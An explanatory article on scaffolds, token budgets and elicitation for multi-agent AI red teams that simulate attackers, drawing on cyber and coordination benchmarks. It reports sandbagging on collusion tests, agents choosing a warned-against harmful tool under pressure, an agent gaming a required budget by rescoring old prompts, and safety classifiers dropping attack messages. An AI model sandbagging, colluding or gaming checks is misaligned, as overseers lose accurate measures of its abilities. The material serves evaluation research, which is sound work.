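# Scaffolding and elicitation for multi-agent red teams

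## What are multi-agent red teams, scaffolds and elicitation?

A multi-agent red team is a group of AI agents that act together as an attacker, so that evaluators can measure how much harm such a group could do. Evaluators have mostly tested AI systems one at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) criticised this practice in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, arguing that AI systems will soon interact routinely and that groups of agents could combine to develop dangerous capabilities that no single member has. Testing for this requires a group that can work together, and a badly built group can fail for reasons that have little to do with its members' abilities.

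### An agent and its loop

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, but on its own it cannot open a file or run a program. An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next action. *Building effective agents* is a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It distinguishes agents, which work out the sequence of steps as they go, from "workflows", in which a programmer fixes the sequence in advance.

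*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The software around the model builds a prompt from this request, general instructions, a list of the available tools and a note on which folder the agent is working in. The model replies with a tool call, in this case a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The software runs the command, adds the printed text to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can then return another tool call, such as an edit. The loop stops when the model returns a message for the user and no further tool call. In Bolin's example, the model tells the user that the diagram is in place. The user complains that it lacks the bike shed, and the loop starts again with the complaint at the end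 of the history.

Models process text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including both input and output. Codex sends the whole history back at every step, so the prompt keeps growing, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window. Once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction, and the agent continues from there.

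The growing prompt also raises cost, because the model rereads the earlier steps on every call. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the prompt is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has read about 5 million tokens in total. Caching, which reuses computation from earlier calls, removes much of this expense, as Bolin explains. A token budget is the amount of text that agents may read and write before evaluators stop a run. Two budgets of the same size can be very different if one counts all the text the model rereads and the other counts only what it newly writes. The difference is larger in a team, because another agent has to read every message an agent sends.

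The scaffold is the software around the model, which many sources, including Bolin's, call the "harness". It supplies the prompts, the tools and any memory the agent has. A scaffold for a team also needs ways to divide work and communicate. *Async multi-agent orchestration* (Chen, 2026), a short Anthropic tutorial, handles communication with only a shared mailbox and two extra tools, one for sending a message and one for waiting until a message arrives. If an agent writes a message in its ordinary output without using the sending tool, no other agent receives it. The tutorial also has a version in which a lead agent starts helpers and dismisses them when they have reported back. An agent that divides a task, hands out the parts and combines the results is an orchestrator, and the agents it starts are subagents. A peer team has no orchestrator. Its members have the same tools and task description,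 and they message one another directly.

### Two meanings of "red team"

The term "red team" comes from Cold War military simulations, in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side. Cybersecurity adopted the term, and the AI field borrowed it from there, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its meaning changed along the way. At a public "red team" contest in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to coax eight language models into misbehaving, which didn't require breaking into anything. One way to do this was to get a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem. Some of the organisers acknowledged that their use of the term was ambiguous.

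The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *red team* and *artificial intelligence red-teaming* separately in its glossary. A red team is a group of people authorised to emulate what a potential adversary could do against an organisation's security, while artificial intelligence red-teaming is structured testing "to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The distinction is less clear in practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes the search for harmful capabilities in its definition of red teaming for AI models, so the term covers testing both whether a chatbot leaks a credit card number and whether a model could help write an attack.

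A group of agents can attack another AI system, for example by sending it thousands of manipulative prompts, to produce a list of that system's flaws. It can also stand in for an attacker, for example by trying to break into a practice network, to estimate what an attacker with such agents could achieve. From here on, the main subject is the second use. Failure means something different in each case. If agents find no flaws in a chatbot, the chatbot may be robust, or the agents may have been poor testers. If agents fail to break into a practice network that skilled people can break into, we already know the network can be breached, so the remaining question is whether the agents could have done better with better equipment.

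### Coordinated behaviour

Coordinated behaviour means that several agents adjust their actions to one another in pursuit of a shared result. Many agents can work on one problem without being a team in this sense. For example, if fifty agents each search their own piece of code and never learn what the others found, they are working independently, even though the combined result may be impressive.

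An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared the two arrangements. The researchers gave each of 45 agents its own virtual machine and told them all to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent judged which findings were new and valid. For comparison, the researchers assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the agents on the forum found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

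Some of that apparently large advantage for coordination probably came from the forum group's freedom to look where bugs were easy to find. The independent agents were told to search only the core directories of each project, and about half of the forum group's finds were elsewhere. Within the core directories, the two methods used roughly the same number of tokens per vulnerability. A fairer test would compare the team with an uncoordinated baseline that has the same number of agents or the same token budget, no communication between agents, and otherwise the same freedom. The coordination gain is the team's score minus the score of the best such baseline at equal token use.

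Similar behaviour is easy to mistake for coordination. When Anthropic had a group of agents build a computer game together, 18 of 30 agents named their code branch "mvp-game-loop" without agreeing to do so. They chose the same name because they ran on the same model and came online at the same moment. In a shared project, this kind of duplication is more likely to cause a collision than to help.

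The reverse also happens: agents can coordinate without exchanging a word. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten agents each propose a whole number, with the aim that the ten numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses, did not know how many they were, and heard only "too high" or "too low". If all ten respond to "too high" with the same cut, the total overshoots in the other direction, and the group swings back and forth. It succeeds when members settle into different, complementary roles. One of Riedl's measures compares the group with the sum of its parts:

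$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's total error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and $I$ (mutual information) is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive $S$ means that the group's error gives more information about the next round's error than the members' guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. Overlap between agents can make $S$ negative even when they complement one another, so Riedl also used other measures and compared the results with scrambled records. One kind of scrambling shifts the agents' guesses in time relative to each other, which preserves each agent's habits but removes any coordination between them.

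All the groups showed some structure of this sort. Agents combined stable individual roles with complementary contributions towards the target only when they had individual personas and were told to think about what the others might do. Riedl did not try to show that a group beats a single agent at this game, and a team can be well coordinated without gaining anything from it.

### Capability and propensity

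A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is "what it *tends* to do" (*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, 2026). Which of the two a multi-agent test measures depends largely on the instructions. Evaluators are measuring capability if they tell five agents to attack a network together and give them a message channel. To measure propensity, they can instead give the agents an ordinary office task and watch whether they start to conspire.

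*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) isolates propensity in single agents. Each agent received a task and two tools that could both complete it, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning against the harmful one. The safe tool then kept returning errors while the researchers applied pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Because the agent knew how to use both tools, its choice reflected inclination, not skill. That inclination was easy to shift. When the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent name but left its function and the warnings unchanged, the score for choosing it rose from 15.8% to 59.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model.

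Propensities can also distort a test of capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared systems with similar abilities and found that differences in tendencies, such as risk aversion and giving opinions on things they do not know about, predictably affected how well the systems did at tasks. A team of agents may therefore score badly because its members cannot work together or because they are not inclined to, and the score alone does not show which.

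Regulators have adopted the distinction. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, lists long-horizon planning and autonomous operation among the capabilities that can create risk. It lists "colluding" with other AI systems under propensities, along with mis-coordination and conflict. That classification is reasonable but incomplete, because collusion takes ability as well as inclination.

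### Elicitation and its two purposes

Elicitation means getting a model to show in a test what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists several methods. Evaluators can write prompts that encourage the model to think strategically or to break a task into parts. They can give it tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. They can have it produce many answers and keep the best, or place it in an agent scaffold that guides it through repeated steps. They can also use a multi-agent set-up, in which several instances of a model criticise or debate each other's work to reach a better conclusion.

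The multi-agent item on the institute's list of elicitation methods is narrower than a team of attackers, since debate serves mainly to improve an answer. But its inclusion means that a team is an elicitation method, so evaluators who test only single agents have left one out. Evaluators can also apply the other methods to every member of a team. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, is not on the institute's list but is common elsewhere. The elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do with better elicitation, can be large.

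How much elicitation is enough depends on whom the test is meant to represent. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, treats elicitation as a way to set an upper limit on how dangerous a model will be in use, and distinguishes two purposes.

One of them, which Redwood Research's essay calls human-bounding elicitation, estimates the most that a human adversary could get out of a model, for instance by fine-tuning it or building a scaffold for it. A red team takes the adversary's place, and the estimate holds if the red team is at least as capable as the people it represents. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber these terrorists, and each is likely to be more skilled, so what the contractors cannot get the model to do, the terrorists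 probably cannot either. No red team can match everything that the research community will invent later, so Redwood recommends that developers repeat the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve.

Adversaries also differ in means, and UK AISI notes that some lack the computing resources for demanding methods such as multi-agent frameworks. The software is less of an obstacle, since Chen's tutorial code is public and runs with any ordinary access key for Anthropic's models. It is therefore hard to argue that a red team represents adversaries with a reasonable budget if it never tries a multi-agent scaffold. Similarly, signatories to the European Commission's code undertake to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors, as well as the scaffolds and tools that people are likely to use with the model.

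Generalization-bounding elicitation, Redwood's other category, concerns what the model might do on its own once in use, when some situation brings out dangerous behaviour that the tests never triggered. No human adversary is involved, so comparing the skills of two groups of people does not help. A common approach is to prompt a helpful-only model, a version that its developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. This removes ordinary refusals but may not remove sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to look safer than it is. It also does not help when the model's best strategy is one that no human would think to suggest.

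Redwood's essay considers a developer who collects ten dangerous tasks, fine-tunes the model on five of them to bring out its full ability, and tests it on the other five. If collusion is one of the test tasks and the model does poorly at it, the developer cannot conclude that the model is unable to collude. The model may be sandbagging on that one task, which is an especially valuable one to hide, and training on the other five would not have corrected this. If the developer instead includes collusion in the training tasks, the model may learn to collude during fine-tuning, and a high score would no longer show what it could do before.

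## Why does weak elicitation make coordinated threats look smaller, and by how much?

A red-team test shows what the team did with the scaffold and budget it had. An attacker who builds a better scaffold for the same model, or pays for longer runs, may get further. The best test result is therefore a minimum for what that attacker could achieve, and evaluators who treat it as a maximum will underestimate the threat. This problem also affects tests of single agents, but it is probably worse for teams, which have extra ways to fail.

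### The lower-bound argument

Let $S(m, h, b)$ be the true success rate of model $m$ on some task when it runs in scaffold $h$ with token budget $b$, meaning the rate over a very large number of runs. Evaluators try some set $T$ of scaffolds and budgets, and an attacker can choose from some set $A$. If the attacker could use everything that the evaluators used, then

$$\max_{(h,b)\,\in\,T} S(m,h,b) \;\le\; \max_{(h,b)\,\in\,A} S(m,h,b)$$

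The attacker can copy the evaluators' best set-up, so the right-hand side is at least as large as the left, and it is larger if $A$ contains something better. The difference is the elicitation gap for that attacker. Suppose evaluators try two scaffolds with true success rates of 10% and 20%. The attacker can then reach at least 20%, and might reach 60% with a scaffold the evaluators didn't try.

Evaluators learn more from successes than from failures. If a team of agents breaks into a practice network once, evaluators know that such a team can do it, but fifty failures with the same scaffold show only that this scaffold rarely works on that network. Developers who want to show that a model is safe to release usually point to failures.

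The argument concerns true rates, but evaluators see measured ones, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. It also assumes that evaluators give the agents no help that the attacker would lack. If they tell the agents which machine on the network is vulnerable, for example, the team may succeed more often than a real attacker's would.

### Why teams lose more

A single agent only has to get the technical work right, but the members of a team must also accept their roles (agents sometimes drop an adversarial one), receive messages in time to act on them, use the information in them, and combine their results. Suppose one agent in a set-up like Chen's mailbox finds an administrator's password and reports it without using the tool for sending messages. The agent trying to log in never learns the password, and the attack stalls even though both agents did their technical work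 correctly.

Suppose a joint attack takes ten steps, some of them technical and some of them handovers between agents, and it succeeds only if every step does. If each step works with probability $p$, the attack succeeds with probability $p^{10}$, which is 35% when $p$ is 0.90 and 74% when $p$ is 0.97. A scaffold that raises the reliability of each step from 0.90 to 0.97, for example by confirming that messages have arrived, therefore more than doubles the team's success rate.

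With less reliable steps, evaluators can miss the threat entirely. If each step works 70% of the time, the attack succeeds in just under 3% of runs, and evaluators who run it 20 times have a 56% chance of seeing no successes. They could easily conclude that the agents lack the ability, even though the same agents would succeed in about a third of runs if each step worked 90% of the time.

This calculation assumes that all ten steps are necessary and equally reliable, that the team can't repeat a failed step, and that success at one step is independent of success at the others. Real failures often cluster, because an agent that misunderstands the task at the start will probably get several steps wrong in the same run. For the same reliability per step, clustering raises the overall success rate. In the extreme case, one run in ten goes wrong at every step and the other nine go right throughout,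 so each step is still 0.90 reliable but the team succeeds 90% of the time. If failures are independent but the team notices each one and gets a second attempt with the same odds, the reliability of each step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and the overall success rate rises from 35% to 90%. The numbers are therefore only illustrative, but a scaffold can supply checks and retries, so a test without them may miss much of what the team can do.

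*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse agents do at ordinary programming when they work in pairs. Two agents were each asked to add one feature to the same software project. They worked in separate copies of the project and could message each other. The features were compatible, but usually required changes to overlapping code. A pair succeeded only if its changes could be merged and the result passed the tests for both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, succeeded about 25% of the time, around half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. The paired agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises to each other and misjudged what their partners were doing.

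Khatua and colleagues studied the models' own ability to cooperate, so they did not compare scaffolds. *Relic* (2026) compares them on 47 of the benchmark's tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 in every role. A single agent solved 26 tasks, two agents in the benchmark's official set-up solved 13, and two agents in the Relic scaffold solved 28. The model and the tasks were the same, so most of the difference between 13 and 28 presumably comes from the scaffold.

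That comparison also shows how weak elicitation can distort an estimate of the coordination gain. In the official set-up, Opus 4.6 succeeds half as often when working as a pair as it does alone. With Relic, the pair completes two more tasks than the single agent, a lead too small to show that the pair is better. Evaluators who equip their single agents well and their teams badly can measure a negative coordination gain for agents that are able to cooperate.

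### What better scaffolds have changed

Some of the largest gains on record came from lifting a severe restriction. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a set of security tests from Meta, included tasks in which a model received the source code of a small, flawed program and had to reply with a single string that would trigger the flaw. The model could not run the program, and the required format left no room for reasoning. Models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt this kind of attack or defence.

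Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the task was unrealistically hard, because people who look for vulnerabilities work by forming guesses and testing them. They built a scaffold called Naptime, which gave models a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on whether an exploit had worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests, in which the model makes a program write past the end of a block of memory, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the "advanced memory corruption" tests.

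These headline figures combine the effect of the tools with the effect of repeated attempts. On buffer overflows, the tools accounted for most of the gain. With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 in one attempt and only 0.20 when Glazunov and Brand kept the best of 20, but it scored 0.71 in a single attempt with Naptime. On memory corruption, a better crash detector doubled its single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32 without Naptime. Adding Naptime raised the score to 0.36, and keeping the best of 20 attempts raised it to 0.76. Some of the programs had an unintended easy crash, and removing it lowered the 0.76 to 0.55.

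Among the weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo barely benefited from Naptime on buffer overflows, scoring 0.21 over 20 attempts with it and 0.19 without it. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit from a complex set of tools. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 0.26 over 20 attempts, largely because the original prompt did not include an instruction to find a vulnerability and exploit it. When they added one sentence with that instruction, the score rose to 0.72.

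Later that year, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reported that agents without elaborate tools solved nearly all of a set of beginners' hacking exercises. An earlier system with specialised interactive tools had solved 72 of 100. Together with Naptime, this suggests that agents gain most from the first improvements, which let them run code, see the results and try again. Adding complexity after that is less certain to help.

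Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a controlled comparison on much newer models. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, which require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the design in advance and tested five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. One scaffold was ReAct, a plain loop in which a single agent alternates between reasoning and acting. Another had a planner write a plan and an executor carry it out. The multi-agent scaffold had a planner, an actor with tools and a rater that could ask for more work, with the same model in all three roles. Here is the share of correct answers on the harder questions, leaving out runs that a software fault ended early:

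| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

All three Claude models did much better with the multi-agent scaffold than with ReAct, and Opus had the largest gap, at 28 percentage points. The advantage was 6 points for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5, too small to distinguish from chance. A team scaffold that works well for one developer's models may therefore do little for another's.

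The 28-point gap is uncertain because only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. All the unfinished runs used Claude models, and most were lost to a fault in how the software handled failed web requests. Counting them as wrong answers reduces Opus's gap to 14 points, but that unfairly penalizes the scaffolds for a fault they didn't cause. Leaving them out may overstate the gap, because the fault tended to occur after compaction had removed old links from an agent's history. Compaction happens in long runs, which were probably the ones on difficult questions.

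The scaffolds also differed in their tools. ReAct had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it had no text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of structure and tools, as Starace acknowledges. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them gives a better measure of the effect of structure. Opus scored almost the same in both, Haiku scored 26 points higher with the multi-agent scaffold, and Gemini scored 11 points higher with the planner and executor. A large part of Opus's 28-point difference may therefore come from the tools, but structure alone can still make a big difference to some models, and it isn't obvious beforehand which structure will suit which model.

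Even the multi-agent scaffold was small, with three roles taking turns on a single question. Starace's results are good evidence that scores depend on scaffolds, but only indirect evidence about teams whose members work at the same time and must keep one another informed.

Other comparisons have found much smaller differences. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, checked whether its own simple scaffolds made models look worse than they are. It compared them with Claude Code and Codex, coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. METR estimated the time horizon of each model and scaffold combination, a measure of the longest tasks it can handle, expressed in the time a skilled person would need. It then resampled its data many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's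 ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million barely changed its result.

The transcripts partly explain this. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help when no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end and submitted its solution, even though it had assessed the solution as not very good at the last step. People mostly use these products interactively, checking on the agent as it works, whereas METR's agents worked alone. The effort put into a scaffold is therefore a poor predictor of its test performance. But METR compared only reasonably good scaffolds, so its result does not show how much a bad one would lower performance.

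*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a similar comparison by Sun and colleagues, in which five scaffolds around one model differed by 4.9 points, while twelve models in one scaffold differed by 16.8. The evidence is mixed on whether the differences between scaffolds shrink as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that complex scaffolds generally helped stronger models less on a benchmark of real software bugs, although the decline was not smooth in every model family. Starace had predicted the same pattern for GAIA, but the most capable Claude model gained the most on the harder questions.

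I expect the gap to be smallest where models have had the most practice, and the reassuring results come mainly from programming. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that tasks precise enough for a benchmark are also precise enough for developers to train on. A model that has often worked alone in a simple loop may need little help from its scaffold to do so again. CooperBench's official pairs are a reason to doubt that the same holds for a team attacking a network together.

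Prompts can matter as much as structure. In 2026, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an optimisation task: discover a hidden judge's taste. The agent wrote instructions for a model that produced poems, and the judge scored a limited number of them. The researchers told the agent that near-perfect scores were possible and advised it on how to search. Whenever it tried to finish, they replaced it with a fresh agent that received a summary and all the earlier results. Together, these changes roughly doubled the scores at every budget. When GPT-5.5 did the same kind of task, the statement that near-perfect scores were possible alone raised its result from 0.13 to 0.41.

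Other attempts to make the agent work harder failed. When the researchers required it to use 95% of its scoring allowance before finishing, it used up the remainder by rescoring old prompts in huge batches. A more complex scaffold, in which a manager divided the allowance among subagents, brought no improvement. These tasks are very different from a cyberattack, but stopping early would matter there too. A red team whose members give up after a few failed attempts will look less capable than it is, and adding a manager won't necessarily fix that.

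### Token budgets

Evaluators also have to decide when to stop a run. This choice used to make little difference, because agents would lose track of what they were doing and extra tokens only added cost. But UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, found that models released since November 2025 could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field. Agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which most attackers can afford.

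UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which followed in July 2026, measures the effect in time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. On the institute's narrow cyber tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. Progress across the field also looks faster with the larger budget. Over the past year of releases, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

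A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. One of UK AISI's practice networks, *The Last Ones*, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Evaluators who had stopped at 10 million would have seen only failures. Attackers would most want a team for long, many-part attacks, so low caps are likely to hide the cases that a multi-agent test is for.

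*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind these results, shows that the effect depends heavily on the task. It compares the token budgets evaluators typically use with much larger ones on seven benchmarks, using one simple scaffold with compaction. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 12 points on average on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens also added 12 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The larger budgets added only 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, but evaluators already gave these two software benchmarks several million tokens or more. On a medical benchmark, the gain was 0.3 points even though the usual budget was tiny.

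The cyber tasks were among those where more tokens kept helping. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on 71 hacking exercises were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, and so were three of five models on *The Last Ones* at 100 million. These scores are therefore lower bounds even for the simple scaffold that produced them. A likely reason for the continued improvement is that hacking gives an agent many chances to check its work, since it can see whether an exploit runs or fails and respond.

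Not every test of cyber skills fits this pattern. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which reports a joint exercise by several national AI institutes, found that a much larger budget hardly improved one model's success on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with the budget, but unevenly across models. On a defensive task where agents searched security logs for signs of an intrusion, the extra budget often went on more searches after the agent had already missed the key clue. More tokens mainly help agents that can still recover from their mistakes, rather than those that have gone wrong without noticing.

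Returns from larger budgets also diminish. On UK AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so each gain required twice as much extra budget as the last. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems kept improving over the whole range, but more and more slowly.

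A low token cap hurts a team more than a single agent because the team has to split its budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten independent runs that split the same number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. This is an uncoordinated baseline, as defined earlier. On Humanity's Last Exam, where a short attempt can succeed, splitting the largest budget raised the score from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, where agents work through long tasks on a computer, it raised the score only from 66% to 72%, and splitting helped only once the total budget reached somewhere between 5 million and 10 million tokens. Below that, the separate runs were too short to make progress.

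Ten agents sharing a budget of 5 million tokens would have 500,000 each, and they would spend some of those reading one another's messages. If the team does worse than a single agent with 5 million tokens, the cause may be poor coordination, or it may be that no member had enough tokens to finish its part. Running both the team and the single agent at several budgets would help separate these explanations.

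### Does a strong scaffold overstate the model?

Evaluators who work hard on a scaffold face the opposite complaint, that high scores exaggerate the danger. If they write the plan of attack, divide it into parts and tell each agent what to do and when, a success may reflect their planning more than the model's.

This objection mostly fails if the feared attacker is a human who can build scaffolds. Such a person would also write plans and divide up the work, and what matters is how much damage the person and the model can do together. Redwood's essay calls this case human-bounding. Human help during the run can also be legitimate, because such an attacker would readily help an agent that got stuck. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* recommends that evaluators who want an upper bound step in when an agent gets stuck on something unrelated to the ability in question,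 such as a CAPTCHA or a broken server.

Evaluators can justify giving agents general equipment, such as a message channel, a shared record of progress or a rule that one agent checks another's work, because it is available to anyone who can program or download software. Knowledge of the target is harder to justify. If the evaluators designed the practice network and wrote a plan that leads straight to its weak points, the result applies only to attackers who know their target equally well.

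Feedback on answers raises the same issue. In some runs, McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct. With this feedback, the larger budget added 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 8.3 when the models had to judge their own answers. Someone asking an open research question can't tell the model whether its answer is right, so the larger figure overstates the gain they would get. Such feedback is more realistic in hacking, because the attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

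If the worry is instead that the model will act alone, the objection is a serious one. No evaluator will plan for the model, so the relevant scaffolds are those that surround it in ordinary use and those it would build for itself. Suppose a team of agents succeeds in 70% of runs when evaluators write the plan and assign the roles, and in 20% when the agents get only the goal, the tools and a way to message one another. The 70% is the better estimate for a human attacker with skills similar to the evaluators'. The 20% is closer to what the agents would manage by themselves, and the evaluators' planning accounts for the 50-point difference.

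Even then, the 20% is not an upper limit, because the agents might do better with more tokens or a clearer goal, or they might be sandbagging. The 70% is also relevant to a model acting alone, because it shows that the agents can carry out every part of the attack once someone has planned it. They mainly lack planning, which a later model or an ordinary product may supply. According to METR, the main agent in Claude Code can already start subagents to search code or plan its next steps, so a model in everyday use may have some of the scaffolding that evaluators would otherwise have to build.

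OpenAI similarly advises outside evaluators to choose the scaffold according to the claim they want to support. For a claim about what a system can do under strong elicitation, it recommends the strongest credible set-up. It notes that a scaffold that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task it never completes in a simpler one. For a multi-agent red team, evaluators could run the same attack with and without a plan of their own, publish both success rates, and say which parts of the plan they wrote.

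## How is a multi-agent scaffold built?

A multi-agent scaffold runs several agent loops and passes text between them. The software can be short, but it involves many small design choices that affect what a team can achieve, such as whether every agent may read the whole task and what happens to a message while its recipient is busy.

### Starting the agents and giving them the task

An evaluator can start a fixed number of agents together, or start one agent and give it a tool for creating others. With the second approach, the model determines the size of the team, and models differ in how readily they delegate. The Claude Agent SDK is Anthropic's kit for building agents on the software behind Claude Code. According to its guide, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) delegates more readily than earlier Claude models, so when Opus 5 runs with the kit's Claude Code prompt, the software adds a line telling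 it not to create subagents unless asked. If evaluators keep this default and find one agent doing all the work, they may only have measured the effect of that line.

A role is mostly text in an agent's prompt and a list of tools. UK AISI's *Deep Agent* describes a ready-made orchestrator in Inspect, the institute's open-source software for running evaluations. The orchestrator has three kinds of subagent. By default, the researcher and the planner can only read files, while the general worker gets all the orchestrator's tools. Such restrictions prevent accidents, but they can also weaken a red team. For example, a scout that finds an unlocked machine but has no command line must pass the discovery to another agent, and that handoff can fail.

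The builder also decides which agents see the task description. In the Claude Agent SDK, a subagent normally starts with a fresh conversation and receives only a written instruction from the parent agent. The parent must include in that instruction any file path or password it has learned that the subagent needs. The alternative is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation. A fork needs no briefing, but it also inherits the parent's mistaken assumptions and has less room left in its context window.

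### Messages and shared files

A model reads new text only when the software calls it again, so a message has to wait until its recipient finishes the current step. In Claude Code's experimental agent teams feature, each agent has a mailbox file on disk. Anthropic explains that the software reports a message as sent only after writing it to the recipient's file, and gives the sender an error if the write fails. In earlier versions, one malformed entry blocked all delivery to a mailbox until the user deleted the file. A team with this fault would have looked uncooperative in a test even if its members were sending sensible messages.

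Safety features can have the same effect. In one of Claude Code's permission modes, a classifier reviews every message between agents, and blocked messages never arrive. This precaution is reasonable for ordinary office work, but red-team agents have to discuss attacks with one another, and the classifier may block those messages. Evaluators who use such a product need to check how many messages it dropped.

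Messages suit short, urgent news. Longer results need a shared place, such as a folder, a code repository, a forum or a task list. Agent teams have a task list on which each task is pending, in progress or completed, and no agent can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. The software uses a file lock when an agent claims a task so that two agents can't take the same one. The lock doesn't protect the files that agents edit as they work, and Anthropic warns that two agents who edit the same file will overwrite each other's changes. Agents sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it.

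Inspect's orchestrator keeps a notebook that its subagents cannot open by default, so their rough notes don't clutter it. If evaluators give the subagents write access, they can use the notebook to leave notes for the orchestrator and later subagents.

### Scheduling, budgets and stopping

Agents can take turns or work at the same time. In Microsoft's AutoGen framework, members of a group chat take turns publishing a message to everyone, either in a fixed order or, in a variant documented in *autogen_agentchat.teams*, in an order that a model chooses after reading the conversation. Turn-taking prevents collisions and produces a log that is easy to follow, but it is slower than working in parallel. When agents work simultaneously, the order of events varies between runs. A team may succeed in one run and fail in the next because a message arrived one step later, so evaluators need to repeat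 the test more times.

By default, the parent in Inspect's orchestrator cannot leave a subagent running in the background. If the evaluator turns this option on, up to eight subagents can run at once, and the parent gets tools to list, check on, wait for and cancel them, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*.

A token budget can apply to each agent or to the whole team. With a limit of 1 million tokens per agent, a team of five can use 5 million. If agents can create further agents without a cap, the total has no fixed limit. Inspect applies a subagent's limit to each call separately, so a subagent with a 100,000-token limit can use 3 million tokens if an orchestrator calls it 30 times. The Claude Agent SDK can cap how deeply subagents nest, how many run at once and how much the whole query costs. A shared budget makes it easier to compare a team with a single agent, but one member can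 use up everyone's share. Setting a total for the team and a smaller limit for each member keeps the total fixed and prevents one member from using all of it.

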